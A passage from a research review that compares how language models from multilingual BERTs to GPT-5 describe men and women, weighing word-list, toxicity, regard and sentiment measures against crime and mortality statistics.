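| English | 16.5 / 19.5 | 6.4 / 2.8 | 0.17 / 0.04 |
| French | 31.1 / 35.1 | 12.1 / 6.8 | 3.75 / 2.07 |
| Spanish | 31.6 / 32.9 | 14.8 / 6.6 | 0.21 / 0.07 |
| Portuguese | 9.1 / 22.0 | 4.1 / 8.2 | 0.07 / 0.00 |
| Romanian | 49.8 / 25.2 | 15.5 / 4.3 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Men have the higher total only in Romanian, where the gap comes from derogatory words, animal names and words for genitals. Violence can't explain it, because the Romanian model produced no crime words. Nozza and colleagues' Romanian example is "The uncle is a big jerk", which is rude but unrelated to violence, death or sickness.

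The crime column gives the stereotype explanation some support. Men have the higher rate in five of the six languages, and the sixth is a tie at zero. But the rates are tiny next to the totals. Even in French, where crime words were most common, they make up about an eighth of the men's total, and the published French example is a boy "known as a thief". Theft is a crime, but it needn't be violent. (GPT-2 models didn't repeat the pattern consistently: the English one produced more crime words about women.)

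None of the nine categories covers disability, so these results are no evidence about sickness. They are no evidence about death either.

### Scandinavian models and a second scoring method

Touileb and Nozza (2022), in *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models*, wrote the 750 templates that Martinková and colleagues later translated. They tested four Norwegian, three Swedish and two Danish models with these templates. The table gives their average over 12 HurtLex categories, the rate for crime words, and the percentage of completed sentences that Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, rated as toxic.

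| Model | HurtLex average, men / women | Crime, men / women | Toxic sentences, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorBERT | 4.28 / 4.26 | 3.89 / 6.67 | 1.20 / 2.77 |
| NorBERT2 | 2.57 / 2.28 | 1.39 / 2.11 | 0.96 / 2.63 |
| NB-BERT | 1.15 / 1.17 | 5.28 / 6.32 | 0.51 / 1.93 |
| NB-BERT Large | 3.12 / 2.54 | 3.06 / 1.40 | 0.57 / 3.07 |
| SwedishBERT | 3.86 / 3.94 | 2.61 / 1.59 | 0.51 / 2.21 |
| SwedishBERT2 | 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 1.10 |
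| SwedishMegatron | 3.74 / 3.94 | 0.00 / 0.32 | 0.61 / 2.12 |
| DanishBERT | 4.16 / 5.47 | 0.83 / 2.10 | 0.74 / 3.23 |
| DanishRoBERTa | 0.20 / 0.14 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.45 / 1.88 |

The HurtLex columns again appear not to be shares of completions. They may instead count listed words per 100 templates, with 20 completions for each template. That would reconcile NorBERT's 12 rates, which add up to about 50 for each gender, with its HONEST score of 2.6% for 20 completions. NorBERT's crime rate for men would then mean about four crime words in 2,000 completions.

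Men have the higher average HurtLex score in four models and women in five, though some of the differences are negligible. Derogatory words are more common for men in all nine models. Words about prostitution are more common for women in eight, and the ninth produced none. The templates alone therefore don't produce a higher score for men, which makes it less likely that they did so in Czech and Slovak.

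Of all the results, the crime figures fit the stereotype explanation least well. If the models had learned that men are violent, they should produce crime words more often for men. Five models produced them more often for women, and only two more often for men. The other two produced no crime words and returned mostly nonsense, such as punctuation.

One possible reason for the opposite result is that the category mixes people who commit crimes with people who suffer them. Touileb and Nozza's examples of harmful Norwegian completions include fathers "known as" terrorists and women who "dream of being" raped. They don't report the category of either word, but both would fit under crime. If both are in that category, they add the same amount to its rate, even though the fathers are perpetrators and the women are victims in a sentence that itself expresses a vicious idea about women.

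The results also offer a small test of selective writing as an explanation. NorBERT was trained on newspapers and Wikipedia, and its crime rate for women is the highest in the table. This fits the idea that training on news leads models to write about crime, but not that it leads them to write about violent men. Touileb and Nozza saw no general effect of training text, since models trained only on news and Wikipedia were no less harmful than those trained on rougher web pages.

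The toxicity classifier gives women the higher figure in every model, including the four in which HurtLex gives men the higher figure. For NB-BERT Large, the HurtLex figures are 3.12 for men and 2.54 for women, while the classifier's are 0.57 for men and 3.07 for women. Both methods scored the same completions, so the reversal is due to the scoring method alone. Sexual completions about women may be part of the reason, since a classifier that scores whole sentences could rate them as more toxic than mild insults about men.

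Perspective doesn't support Danish or Norwegian, so Touileb and Nozza used software to translate the sentences into English first. This seems a minor problem, since 96.8% of SwedishBERT's sentences received the same rating in Swedish and in English translation. In most of the mismatches, the translation was correct but Perspective had rated the Swedish original less toxic.

Martinková and colleagues compared their own scores with these and concluded that the Slavic models do up to twice as badly as the Scandinavian ones. That comparison is shaky because each language has its own version of HurtLex, and a longer or messier list will match more words whatever the model produces.

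### Larger English models

*FAIRBELIEF* (Setzu, Marchiori Manerba and colleagues, 2024) used HONEST on 21 English models, from BERT to chat models such as Vicuna and versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters. It scored the 100 most likely completions instead of 20. Average scores ranged from 0.017 for DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, to 0.257 for the smallest Vicuna. Size made little difference in most model families, but the largest Vicuna scored 0.139, about half as much as the smallest.

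Setzu and colleagues report that scores were "far higher" for women than for men, with similarly shaped curves. Two of the researchers also read the top ten completions for 60 templates. Women were often "known as" prostitutes, maids or nurses. The comparable completions for men, farmers and servants, ranked lower. The researchers mention no murderers or sick men, but they didn't break the scores down by category, so crime words could still have been more common for men even though men's total scores were lower.

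### Entries that aren't hurtful, or aren't words

Automatic translation left many errors in HurtLex. Martinková and colleagues had a native speaker check the Czech list, and the speaker accepted 2,231 of about 3,000 entries, or 74%. The speaker checked only whether each entry was a correct Czech word, counting slang and inflected forms as correct, and nobody checked whether the words were hurtful.

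For Slovak and Polish, the team looked the entries up in WordNet, a dictionary database, which contained only 29% of the Slovak entries and 41% of the Polish ones. Checking words against WordNet is stricter than asking a native speaker, so these two lists aren't necessarily worse than the Czech one. Touileb and Nozza briefly checked the Norwegian list and found ambiguous and wrong words there too.

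An entry that isn't a word does little harm, because a model will rarely produce it. At worst, the list lacks a real insult. A real word that isn't hurtful is a bigger problem because it can wrongly raise a score. Stamou and colleagues' work on Greek gives an idea of how many such words there may be. They started with 3,114 entries and had 2,143 left after discarding foreign words, meaningless phrases such as "pudding head", and the word "mozzarella". Four annotators judged the remaining entries, and they all considered just 737 offensive, including 289 that were offensive only in some contexts.

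Under a quarter of the original Greek list passed. Requiring all four to agree is strict, and a majority vote would have kept more. Still, if the Czech list is similar to the Greek one, many of the "hurtful" completions about men and women may be harmless.

A wrongly listed word such as "mozzarella" affects the gap between men's and women's scores only if it appears more often in completions about one gender than the other. An occupation mostly associated with men could appear more often for men, and professions are one of the 17 categories.

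### Masculine forms

The other source of error, a list that holds only masculine forms, makes completions about men look more hurtful than equivalent ones about women. Suppose a model offers *nemocný* ("sick") as one of five completions for "my son is" and the feminine *nemocná* as one of five for "my daughter is". If only *nemocný* is on the list, the son's score would be 0.2 and the daughter's zero.

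Nozza and colleagues found that the Italian list contains *buffone*, *cretino* and *zotico* (clown, moron and lout) but not the feminine forms *buffona*, *cretina* and *zotica*. They blamed such gaps for the higher average rate of derogatory words about men (12.3%, against 9.2% for women) and concluded that their results understate the harm to women.

Missing feminine forms are probably only part of the explanation. English uses "moron" for both men and women, yet the English BERT-type models produced derogatory words more than twice as often for men. Danish, Swedish and Norwegian adjectives almost always take the same form for a man and a woman, and all nine models for those languages also produced derogatory words more often for men. In Portuguese, which does mark gender, derogatory words were twice as common for women. Another reason may be that many general insults usually refer to men.

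The fault matters only if the scoring program counts exact matches alone. If it first reduced each completion to its dictionary form, *nemocná* would become *nemocný* and count. Nozza and colleagues write only that they check whether a completion is in the list. The example in the instructions for their *HONEST* software removes the spaces around each word and passes it straight to the scorer. The version of the score on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and code, keeps only the conservative entries and strips their accents. None of these descriptions includes a step that reduces completions to dictionary form. Martinková and colleagues don't describe one for their completions either, although they did reduce the list's own entries when they looked them up in WordNet. All these studies therefore most likely used exact matching.

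In Slavic languages, exact matching could miss nouns as well as feminine adjectives, because nouns also change their endings. The first Polish completion for "They changed the girl into a ___" was *dziwkę* ("whore"), the form the word takes after that preposition. If the list contains only the dictionary form, *dziwka*, the most plainly hurtful of the published Polish examples added nothing to the score for women.

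Some inflected forms got into the lists by accident. When Martinková and colleagues reduced the Slovak entries to dictionary form, 801 of them were found in WordNet, up from 644, so the list must contain many inflected forms, some of which may be feminine. The notes on the *HurtLex* download page describe inflected forms as mistakes that volunteers can safely delete if the dictionary form is already there. Stamou and colleagues removed 298 of them from the Greek list. Removing them tidies the dictionary but would make the problem worse for anyone who matches words exactly.

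Nobody appears to have measured how much any of this changes the gap between men and women. For adjectives, it would be simple enough to reduce every completion to its dictionary form and score it again. But nouns such as *vražedkyně*, a woman who murders, have their own dictionary entries, so somebody would have to add them to the list by hand.

Until someone does this, masculine forms remain a possible cause of the higher Czech and Slovak scores for men. However, Czert's low score for neutral subjects gives some reason to doubt that they are the main cause in Czech.

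## GPT-2 on criminals and victims, set against crime statistics

The English words "criminal" and "victim" apply to both men and women, so a test built on them avoids most of the trouble with masculine forms. OpenAI ran such a test in 2019 on GPT-2, a generative model that it released in stages that year because it feared misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) examines whether GPT-2 made its criminals and victims male or female, and compares the results with American crime figures. GPT-2 is now a historical model, but the test separated people who commit crimes from people who suffer them, which the HONEST score can't do.

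### What OpenAI did and found

The team prompted GPT-2 with "The criminal" or "The victim", read at least 100 completions of each, and sorted them into male, female and genderless. A criminal counted as male if the completion used "he" or "his", called the person a man or contained the word "male". The team tested the two largest versions of GPT-2, with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and found no statistically significant difference between them on gender.

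Most of the criminals were men. Their crimes ranged from shootings to cybercrime, and in one completion a man broke into a home in Halifax and knocked a resident unconscious with a shotgun. The victims included only slightly more men than women. More of the male victims were shot, beaten or stabbed, while more of the female victims suffered sexual misconduct and domestic abuse.

The slight lead among victims could be chance. If GPT-2 were equally likely to produce a man or a woman, 100 completions would contain between 40 and 60 men about 95% of the time, and the sample is smaller than that once genderless completions are excluded. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the strong lead among criminals.

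English grammar may have slightly raised the number of sentences counted as male. In a sentence such as "The criminal always returns to the scene of his crime", "his" refers to any criminal, male or female, but OpenAI's rule would count the sentence as male.

Both prompts also sound like the start of a news story, and the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the BBC, the *Guardian*, CNN and Reuters were all among the 20 largest sources of GPT-2's training text. In one typical completion, a victim is "fatally shot" and pronounced dead in hospital. So the results may reflect the people in crime reporting more than any general picture of men.

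### Why the direction of the prompt matters

A prompt about "the criminal" tests which gender the model gives a person in that role, while "My son is a ___", from the Slavic study, tests how the model describes someone whose gender is already given. These are different measurements, because a model can make nearly all its criminals men and still almost never describe a man as a criminal.

Bayes' rule, which connects a probability in one direction with the probability in the other, shows why:

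Pr(criminal | man) = Pr(man | criminal) × Pr(criminal) / Pr(man).

In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 sentences, each about one person, half are about men and half are about women. If 100 of the people are criminals and 90 of those are men, the share of sentences about men that describe a criminal is 0.90 × 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

The table adds two more invented collections, in which men are again 90% of the criminals.

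| | Few criminals | Many criminals | Few criminals, mostly men in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about men / women | 5,000 / 5,000 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 7,500 / 2,500 |
| Criminals, men / women | 90 / 10 | 1,800 / 200 | 90 / 10 |
| Men's share of criminals | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Share of men who are criminals | 1.8% | 36% | 1.2% |
| Share of women who are criminals | 0.2% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Ratio of men's share to women's | 9 | 9 | 3 |

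A prompt like "The criminal" would give the same result for all three collections. But in the middle one, more than a third of the men are criminals, so a researcher using "My son is a ___" would often find "murderer" and "thief".

The last column shows a further problem. If a text mentions more men than women, men will make up more of its criminals, its victims and nearly every other group in it. Three quarters of the people in that collection are men, and that imbalance, rather than anything about crime, accounts for much of the 90%. OpenAI could have checked for this by also running a neutral prompt, such as "The person" or "The neighbour", and comparing the share of men.

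(Bayes' rule also holds strictly only within one collection of text. A model's probabilities after "The criminal" and after "My son is a" come from different contexts, and nothing forces them to agree with each other.)

The stereotype explanation is about what people believe men are like, and the Slavic templates test that direction, from men to their traits. OpenAI's result is therefore indirect evidence for it at best. The result is much better suited to testing the base-rate explanation, because crime statistics usually take the same form, giving men's share of the people arrested or killed.

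### GPT-2 and the crime figures

Solaiman and colleagues informally compared GPT-2's output with crime statistics. They cite US Department of Justice figures in which men were 73% of the people arrested in 2017, and suggest that GPT-2's male criminals could reflect such statistics, or perceptions that link crime with masculinity. They add that victims of violence in the United States more often perceive the offender as a man. This finding comes from a survey that asks victims about the person who attacked them, so it is closer to a count of offenders than to a stereotype about men.

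The team reports that American men and women are victims of crime about equally often overall. Women suffer more domestic violence and sexual misconduct, while men suffer more of other kinds of violent crime. The victims in GPT-2's completions followed the same pattern.

This is good evidence for the base-rate explanation. If the model had learned only to associate men with violence, we wouldn't expect men and women to suffer different crimes in its completions. But it doesn't rule out the other explanations, because crime reporting probably follows the same broad pattern, and people may well hold stereotypes about which crimes happen to women.

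It also matters which base rate a researcher picks, because men's share varies a good deal.

| Group | Men's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People arrested in the United States, 2017 | 73% | Solaiman and colleagues |
| Crime victims in the United States | About half | Solaiman and colleagues |
| Homicide suspects worldwide, 2021 | 90% | UNODC |
| Homicide victims worldwide, 2021 | 81% | UNODC |
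| Adult homicide victims worldwide, 2021 | 83% | UNODC |
| Homicide victims under 18 worldwide, 2021 | 67% | UNODC |

If 85 of 100 criminals in a model's completions were men, the model would seem to overrepresent men compared with American arrests, by more than chance would explain. But the share would be slightly lower than among homicide suspects. GPT-2's criminals included burglars and hackers as well as gunmen, so arrests are the fairer comparison for the whole group, while the homicide figure would be better for the killers.

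The comparison for victims also depends on the type of crime. GPT-2's nearly even split between men and women matches the figures for crime in general. But if most of its victims had died by homicide, the slight male lead would greatly understate men's share. The completions would need to be sorted by crime before being compared with crime statistics.

The sex ratio of homicide victims also varies with age and place. UNODC reports that girls are 33% of victims under 18 and women are 17% of adult victims, so males outnumber females by about two to one among children and five to one among adults. A template about "my son" doesn't give his age, so it's unclear which ratio the model should match.

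UNODC estimates the 2021 homicide rate at 15 per 100,000 people in the Americas and 2.2 in Europe. The Small Arms Survey found that women make up a larger share of victims in countries where homicide is rare. *Homicide and Gender*, from HEUNI, a European crime research institute affiliated with the United Nations, has older figures that show the same pattern. If base rates drove the completions, models trained on texts from such countries should show a narrow gap between men and women as victims. The HONEST scores for Czech, Slovak and Polish can't test this, because they count victims and killers together.

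### Death rates give a much smaller gap

Homicide causes fewer than one in a hundred deaths worldwide, so men's large share of its victims hardly affects how often the word "dead" should follow "man". Men's shorter life expectancy matters more. It is roughly 71 years worldwide, compared with 76 for women.

In a population whose size and age structure stay constant, the yearly death rate is one divided by life expectancy, which gives about 1.41% for men and 1.32% for women. A man would therefore be about 7% more likely than a woman to die in a given year, but he is more than four times as likely to die by homicide.

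The gap is wider among young adults, for whom accidents and violence make up more of the deaths, so mortality statistics could justify a larger difference in completions about a young soldier or a teenage driver. But for "The man is ___", which gives no age, they can explain only a small excess of words about death. If a model produced such words twice as often for men, something else would have to explain the difference, perhaps which dead people get written about. OpenAI's two prompts don't help with sickness, where the difference between men and women depends on the illness.

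### A grim sentence can still speak well of a man

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019), another study of GPT-2, proposed measuring regard, meaning how favourably a text presents the group it is about. The usual measure, sentiment, covers only how pleasant the text is overall, and unpleasant words don't always reflect badly on the person in the sentence.

"The Woman Worked as a Babysitter" distinguishes sentiment from regard, which is how a text portrays the person it describes. A sentence about someone "known for his kindness" who had died alone has negative sentiment but positive regard, while one about a pimp whose friend was happy has positive sentiment but negative regard. In harmful completions about men, "murderer" should lower both scores, while "dead" and "sick" should mostly lower sentiment. Regard is therefore better suited than sentiment to testing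 the stereotype explanation.

The team wrote ten openings, five about respect, such as "The man was known for", and five about occupation, such as "The man worked as". They generated 500 completions from the smallest GPT-2 for each group and each kind of opening. To score the completions, they trained a classifier on 212 hand-labelled sentences. It matched human labels about 78% of the time in a test on only 30 sentences.

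GPT-2 was more negative about men than about women after the respect openings, but more negative about women after the occupation openings, where "prostitute" came up often. A small change in the opening therefore reversed the result, even with the same model and classifier.

The negative regard for men is consistent with GPT-2 sometimes portraying men as bad people. It doesn't show that GPT-2 portrays them as violent, because the classifier's label is the same for a man known for murder and a man known for laziness. Later researchers have used regard to compare OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.

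### Actors and actresses in BOLD

Researchers wrote all the prompts described so far, and may have steered the models without meaning to. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) took its prompts from Wikipedia instead. It contains 23,679 prompts, each the first six to nine words of an English sentence, such as "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who". The 3,204 prompts for comparing men and women are all about actors and actresses, to keep differences in profession out of the comparison.

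The team tested BERT, GPT-2 and CTRL, a generative model that can write in a chosen style. They also scored the original Wikipedia sentences for comparison, which the HurtLex studies did not do. Across all the texts, 6.9% of those about men and 4.7% of those about women had negative sentiment, a statistically significant difference. The shares with positive sentiment were 17.0% and 17.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

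They also used word ratings to detect particular emotions. The middle columns below give the share of texts about men that conveyed each emotion minus the share for women, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of texts that the regard classifier rated negative.

| Source of text | Anger | Sadness | Fear | Negative regard, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.17 | 1.93 | 1.93 | 7.4% / 5.8% |
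| BERT | 2.18 | 1.47 | 2.00 | 3.5% / 2.8% |
| GPT-2 | 1.17 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 27.9% / 33.0% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 1.40 | 1.93 | 1.77 | 7.3% / 5.4% |
| CTRL, opinion style | 2.35 | 3.79 | 4.16 | 10.8% / 8.5% |
| CTRL, thought style | 1.54 | 2.81 | 2.78 | 8.8% / 6.7% |

All the models produced more angry, sad and fearful text about men than about women. Wikipedia's volunteers did too, and GPT-2's gaps between men and women are no larger than Wikipedia's. The gaps in CTRL's Wikipedia style are close to those in Wikipedia itself. Only CTRL's opinion and thought styles, which draw on two Reddit forums, have larger gaps than Wikipedia for all three emotions.

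Dhamala and colleagues conclude that most of the models show larger social biases than Wikipedia, but the figures for negative regard towards men hardly support this. Wikipedia's rate of negative regard is 1.28 times as high for men as for women, and the ratios for BERT and the three styles of CTRL are between 1.25 and 1.35. GPT-2 shows more negative regard towards women than towards men.

Men also received more positive regard than women from every source, including Wikipedia. Text written by people or generated by models can apparently be both more positive and more negative about men than about women. This fits the Czech completions for "My son is a ___", which included both "hero" and "murderer".

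The prompts for men and women are different sentences about different people, so some of the gap may come from the actors themselves. More of the men may have played killers, and a sentence about such a role would convey fear without accusing the actor of anything. The models could also make up accusations against the actors themselves. BERT continued one sentence about an American actor by calling the person a serial killer convicted of kidnapping and murder. Nobody counted how often the completions described violent roles or how often they made accusations.

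### BOLD in later model reports

Several AI developers adopted BOLD for their own reports. Meta used it to test sentiment in *Llama 2* (2023), and Meta's *Code Llama* (2023) gives the average sentiment of 17 models' text about actors and actresses, on a scale from -1 to 1. Fourteen of the models wrote more positively about actresses, two were nearly even, and StarCoder, a model for writing code, clearly favoured actors.

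For Llama 2, the figures also show the effect of training a model to chat:

| Llama 2 model | Before chat training, actors / actresses | After chat training, actors / actresses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.291 / 0.417 | 0.478 / 0.561 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.315 / 0.438 | 0.463 / 0.527 |
| 34 billion parameters | 0.247 / 0.449 | 0.437 / 0.472 |

Chat training made the text about both men and women more positive and narrowed the gap, most of all in the largest model. The lower average for men may reflect warmer praise of actresses rather than violence in the text about men.

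Other developers' reports are less useful for this question. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) combines actors and actresses into one regard score, which hides any difference between them. *HALF* (2025) ran BOLD on newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that GPT-4.1 used markedly more male-associated language for actors and more female-associated language for actresses. This result concerns gendered wording, which isn't necessarily harmful.

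The most detailed recent results come from Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, who tested 11 Mistral, Llama and Qwen models. Regard was higher for actresses in all 11, and significantly so in ten. Yet five of the models also wrote significantly more toxic text about actresses, and none did so about actors. (The team's summary states that the regard scores reflect the same bias as the toxicity scores, but for gender they point the opposite way.)

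Both results can be true because toxic completions are rare. A model could write warmly about actresses nearly all the time and occasionally produce a vicious sexual remark. In the Scandinavian study, toxicity classifiers also produced a higher figure for completions about women, so the finding that completions about men are more "harmful" seems to depend heavily on measuring something other than toxicity.

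### What it would take to show exaggeration

These studies measure models against different standards. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) calls a model unbiased if it assigns every emotion equally to men and women, on the grounds that no objective distribution exists to compare it with. That is reasonable for emotions, but homicide has a known distribution. Under the same rule, a model that made 90% of its murder suspects men would count as badly biased, even though it would match the world's police records. Dhamala and colleagues compare models with Wikipedia. This comparison shows whether a model widens a gap in human writing, but not whether that writing matches reality.

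To show that a model exaggerates a real difference, a researcher would need to compare its completions with both crime statistics and the training text. The researcher could write openings about a single crime in a single country, such as "Police have charged a suspect with murder. The suspect is", and count the men among the completions. If 90% of real suspects were men, a sample of 100 completions would have to contain at least 96 men before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference. With 1,000 completions, 92% would be enough. The researcher would then count the men among murder suspects in the training text. If men made up 97% of suspects in the completions but 90% in the text, the exaggeration would come from the model. If they made up 97% in both, it would come from the text.

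Even then, the test would show only that the model overstates the share of murderers who are men. Whether it overstates the share of men who are murderers is harder to establish, because murderers are so rare that almost any model that ranks the word highly will overstate that share for both men and women. A better measure would be the ratio of the men's rate to the women's, using sentences that differ only in gender.

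Solaiman and colleagues came closest to testing whether completions about violence exaggerate real-world patterns, but they compared roughly 100 completions per prompt with statistics for crime in general. They showed that GPT-2's completions skew in the same direction as the crime figures, but not that the skew is larger. Neither they nor the teams that used regard and BOLD compared completions about death with mortality figures.

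## The same prompts put to OpenAI models from GPT-2 to GPT-5

The studies of GPT-2 and of newer models used different prompts, which makes it hard to say whether completions about men have changed over time. Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) avoided this problem in *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* by giving the same prompts to OpenAI models from GPT-2 to GPT-5. They also checked the completions for words in HurtLex, the word list used for the Slavic results.

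GPT-2 and GPT-4 used a HurtLex word in a larger share of completions about men than about women (69.6% and 65.6% for GPT-2, 45.2% and 42.0% for GPT-4). With GPT-5, the share was higher for women, at 39.7% compared with 32.9% for men.

Men's share was only slightly higher than women's in the older OpenAI models, 1.06 times at GPT-2 and 1.08 times at GPT-4, and men no longer led by GPT-5. The gap was larger in the Czech and Slovak models, where men's HONEST scores were more than twice women's on the hand-written templates when the team counted 20 words. If a stereotype of violent men caused the lead in the older OpenAI models, it must have weakened by GPT-5 or stopped appearing in the output.

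### Five openings and fifteen settings

The 15 prompts combine "women", "men" or "people" with each of five wordings. Four wordings begin a statement, as in "Women can", "Men cannot", "People should" and "Men should not", and the fifth begins a question, as in "Why are men so". The team ran each prompt 2,000 times in each of 15 settings, which gives 450,000 completions. The settings were four sizes of GPT-2, three versions of GPT-3, six of GPT-4, and GPT-5 twice. GPT-5 received only the prompt in one setting, and in the other it first received a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the user's text) telling it to act as a sentence completion model.

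GPT-2 produced 40,000 completions each for men and women, so a gap of four percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But all those completions came from only five openings, and another five might give a different result. In the earlier GPT-2 study of regard, changing "was known for" to "worked as" reversed which gender the model presented less favourably.

These openings are about men in general, so they suit a test for stereotypes better than a sentence about one man. "Why are men so" also makes an insult a natural completion. Wyer and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts draw out stereotypes more readily than ordinary questions would, and that the shares don't estimate what users normally see.

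GPT-5 didn't always complete the sentence, either. In a response the team calls representative, it answered "Men can" with a list of questions the user might have had in mind. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-5 therefore partly means comparing sentence continuations with a chat assistant's replies.

### Why the shares are so much higher than HONEST scores

An HONEST score is a share of words, but the 69.6% is the share of texts that contained at least one listed word. The texts could be up to 100 words long, so each had many chances to contain one.

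If every word in a text had the same independent probability p of being on the list, the share of texts of n words with at least one listed word would be

share = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.018, a one-word completion has a 1.8% chance of being a listed word, and a 60-word completion has about a 66% chance of containing at least one. The calculation assumes that words are independent, which is not true of real text, but it shows how a low rate per word can produce a share like GPT-2's.

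The share therefore depends on the length of the texts. With the same p, it is about 64% for texts of 56 words, 2.5 points lower than for texts of 60. In one GPT-3 model, completions averaged 59.6 words for women and 56.4 for men. If the GPT-2 texts about men were instead longer by a similar amount, that alone would account for more than half of men's lead in GPT-2.

Some of the fall between GPT-2 and GPT-4 may also reflect shorter texts. The team let GPT-2 add up to 150 tokens, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 up to 100 (roughly 75 English words), then cut all texts to 100 words.

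HurtLex also lists "angry" in its category for the seven deadly sins, and the team found that the word set off false alarms 97% of the time. They stopped using that category as a separate measure, but don't say whether "angry" still counts towards the overall shares. This matters because "angry" is an obvious way to complete "Why are men so".

Words for social groups may matter even more. The team used HurtLex to find texts that mention race, religion, sexuality, disability or age as well as gender. At GPT-4, 10.50% of the texts about men did so, against 1.09% of those about women. This 9.4-point difference is almost three times men's lead over women in the overall HurtLex share, so such mentions could account for the whole lead if the same words count towards both figures. Sexuality and gender identity came up in nearly two thirds of these texts at GPT-4, across all three subjects.

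### Other measures of the same texts disagree

The team also scored the texts with several classifiers. They measured regard, toxicity and positive sentiment. To compare women and men they used a standardised difference,

d = (mean for women − mean for men) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation is a measure of how much the scores vary within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. The table shows which gender fared worse, with the size of d in brackets and its sign left out. For sentiment, it gives the range across the models of each generation.

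| Measure | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HurtLex words | Men | Men | Men | Women |
| Negative regard | Women (0.17) | Women (0.06) | Men (0.42) | Women (0.33) |
| Toxicity | Men (0.06) | Women (0.10) | Women (0.30) | Women (0.54) |
| Positive sentiment | Women (0.03–0.10) | Women (0.04–0.08) | Men (0.31–0.57) | Men (0.40–0.57) |
| Groups of texts about rape | Mostly women | Mostly women | None | None |

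The measures disagree in every generation. GPT-2's texts about men contained more listed words, but its texts about women showed more negative regard. GPT-5's texts about women contained more listed words, showed more negative regard and were more toxic, but their sentiment was more positive.

Whether men or women receive "more harm" therefore depends on the measure and the model. Men fare worse on the word list until GPT-5, on regard only with GPT-4, and on toxicity only with GPT-2, where the difference is tiny.

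Some of these measures are also doubtful. The toxicity classifier, Detoxify, sometimes misclassified statements in favour of equality as attacks on a group, and the team suspects that this kind of language explains the large gap at GPT-5. A sexism detector flagged 21.0% of the texts about women and 5.4% of those about men, but if it was trained mainly on examples of sexism against women, as such detectors usually are, it could easily miss contempt for men.

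Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, had already found similar disagreements in GPT-2 and GPT-3. They gave GPT-3 the Wikipedia openings from BOLD and had it add ten tokens to each. The texts about women were on average 1.83 times as toxic as those about men according to Detoxify, but 0.85 times as toxic according to Perspective. The length of the completion also changed the result. With GPT-2, the same ratio measured by Detoxify was 1.07 after ten tokens and 1.43 after fifty.

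Positive sentiment changed most clearly between GPT-3 and GPT-4, from slightly favouring men to clearly favouring women. Wyer and colleagues read this as overcorrection. Another, simpler explanation may be that newer models reproduce, in unusually cheerful language, a known tendency of people to view women more positively than men. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that positive attributes in model-written stories leaned towards women, and linked this to the same tendency. Either way, as with the texts about actors and actresses, men's lower score may reflect less praise rather than more violence.

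### Texts about rape

The team used a program that sorts texts into clusters by topic. In 15 clusters, "rape" or "raped" was among the eight most characteristic words. Fourteen of them came from GPT-2 or the first two GPT-3 models. The other, a cluster of only 51 texts from the third GPT-3 model, was the only one of the 15 with more texts about men than about women.

The 15 clusters contain about 4,400 texts, or 2% of what the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models wrote. About 61% of these texts answered prompts about women, whereas an even split between "women", "men" and "people" would give a third. So these models wrote about rape considerably more often when the prompt was about women, and HurtLex's higher share for men at GPT-2 does not reflect this.

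The clusters don't separate those who commit violence from those who suffer it. In one GPT-2 completion, women can be "raped, attacked, threatened, tortured, and killed". A GPT-3 completion of "Men can" blamed women's clothing for rape, so the text is about men but the victims are women. In an example from Akyürek and colleagues, Detoxify rated a GPT-2 sentence 0.98 out of 1 for toxicity because a bride in it is raped. Counting all such texts as violent would make women look more closely associated with violence than men are, mostly because women suffer it.

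*Algorithmic bias* (Wyer and Black, 2025), an earlier study of GPT-3, gives a better idea of what the texts about men contained. Wyer and Black used the same 15 prompts to collect 90,000 completions from three versions of the model. Sexual violence was the most common topic in the texts about women, followed by abortion. The most common topic in the texts about men was God, followed by superheroes, urinating, drinking beer and Viagra. From the first version to the third, toxicity rose in the texts about women and fell in those about men. Murder, death and sickness are not among the most common topics Wyer and Black name for men, so such texts evidently didn't dominate, though there could have been some.

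No cluster about rape appeared at GPT-4 or GPT-5. This is good evidence of a large decline, though not quite of a complete disappearance, because a cluster needed at least 25 similar texts. The team also checked individual texts, but they used a set of quoted excerpts and a program that recognises diseases and chemicals. Searching for the word "rape" would have been a more reliable check.

Words such as "harassment" and "abuse" still appeared in the newer models' texts, mostly in statements that nobody should suffer them. Such statements are a natural way to complete "Women should not", though a word list may count them as hurtful.

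### Breast cancer in completions about men

Without the system prompt, GPT-5 named breast cancer in 701 of 10,000 completions about men and in none of 10,000 about women. Real base rates can't explain this, since women make up more than 99% of patients. A belief that men are sickly also seems an unlikely explanation, because it would hardly bring breast cancer to mind.

Wyer and colleagues call the result erasure. They argue that breast cancer, which mainly affects women, has disappeared from the completions about women and reappeared as a topic of debate about men. They base this partly on a cluster of 1,997 texts about men, which they say frame the disease as a matter of men's rights and feminist debate.

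The cluster's size overstates the finding. Only 701 of the texts about men name breast cancer, so at most about a third of the cluster can name it, unless the program that searched for diseases missed many mentions. The example the team prints also doesn't mention men's rights. It comes from GPT-5's list of possible questions after "Men can" and is about whether men can get HPV (a virus that can cause cancer) or breast cancer.

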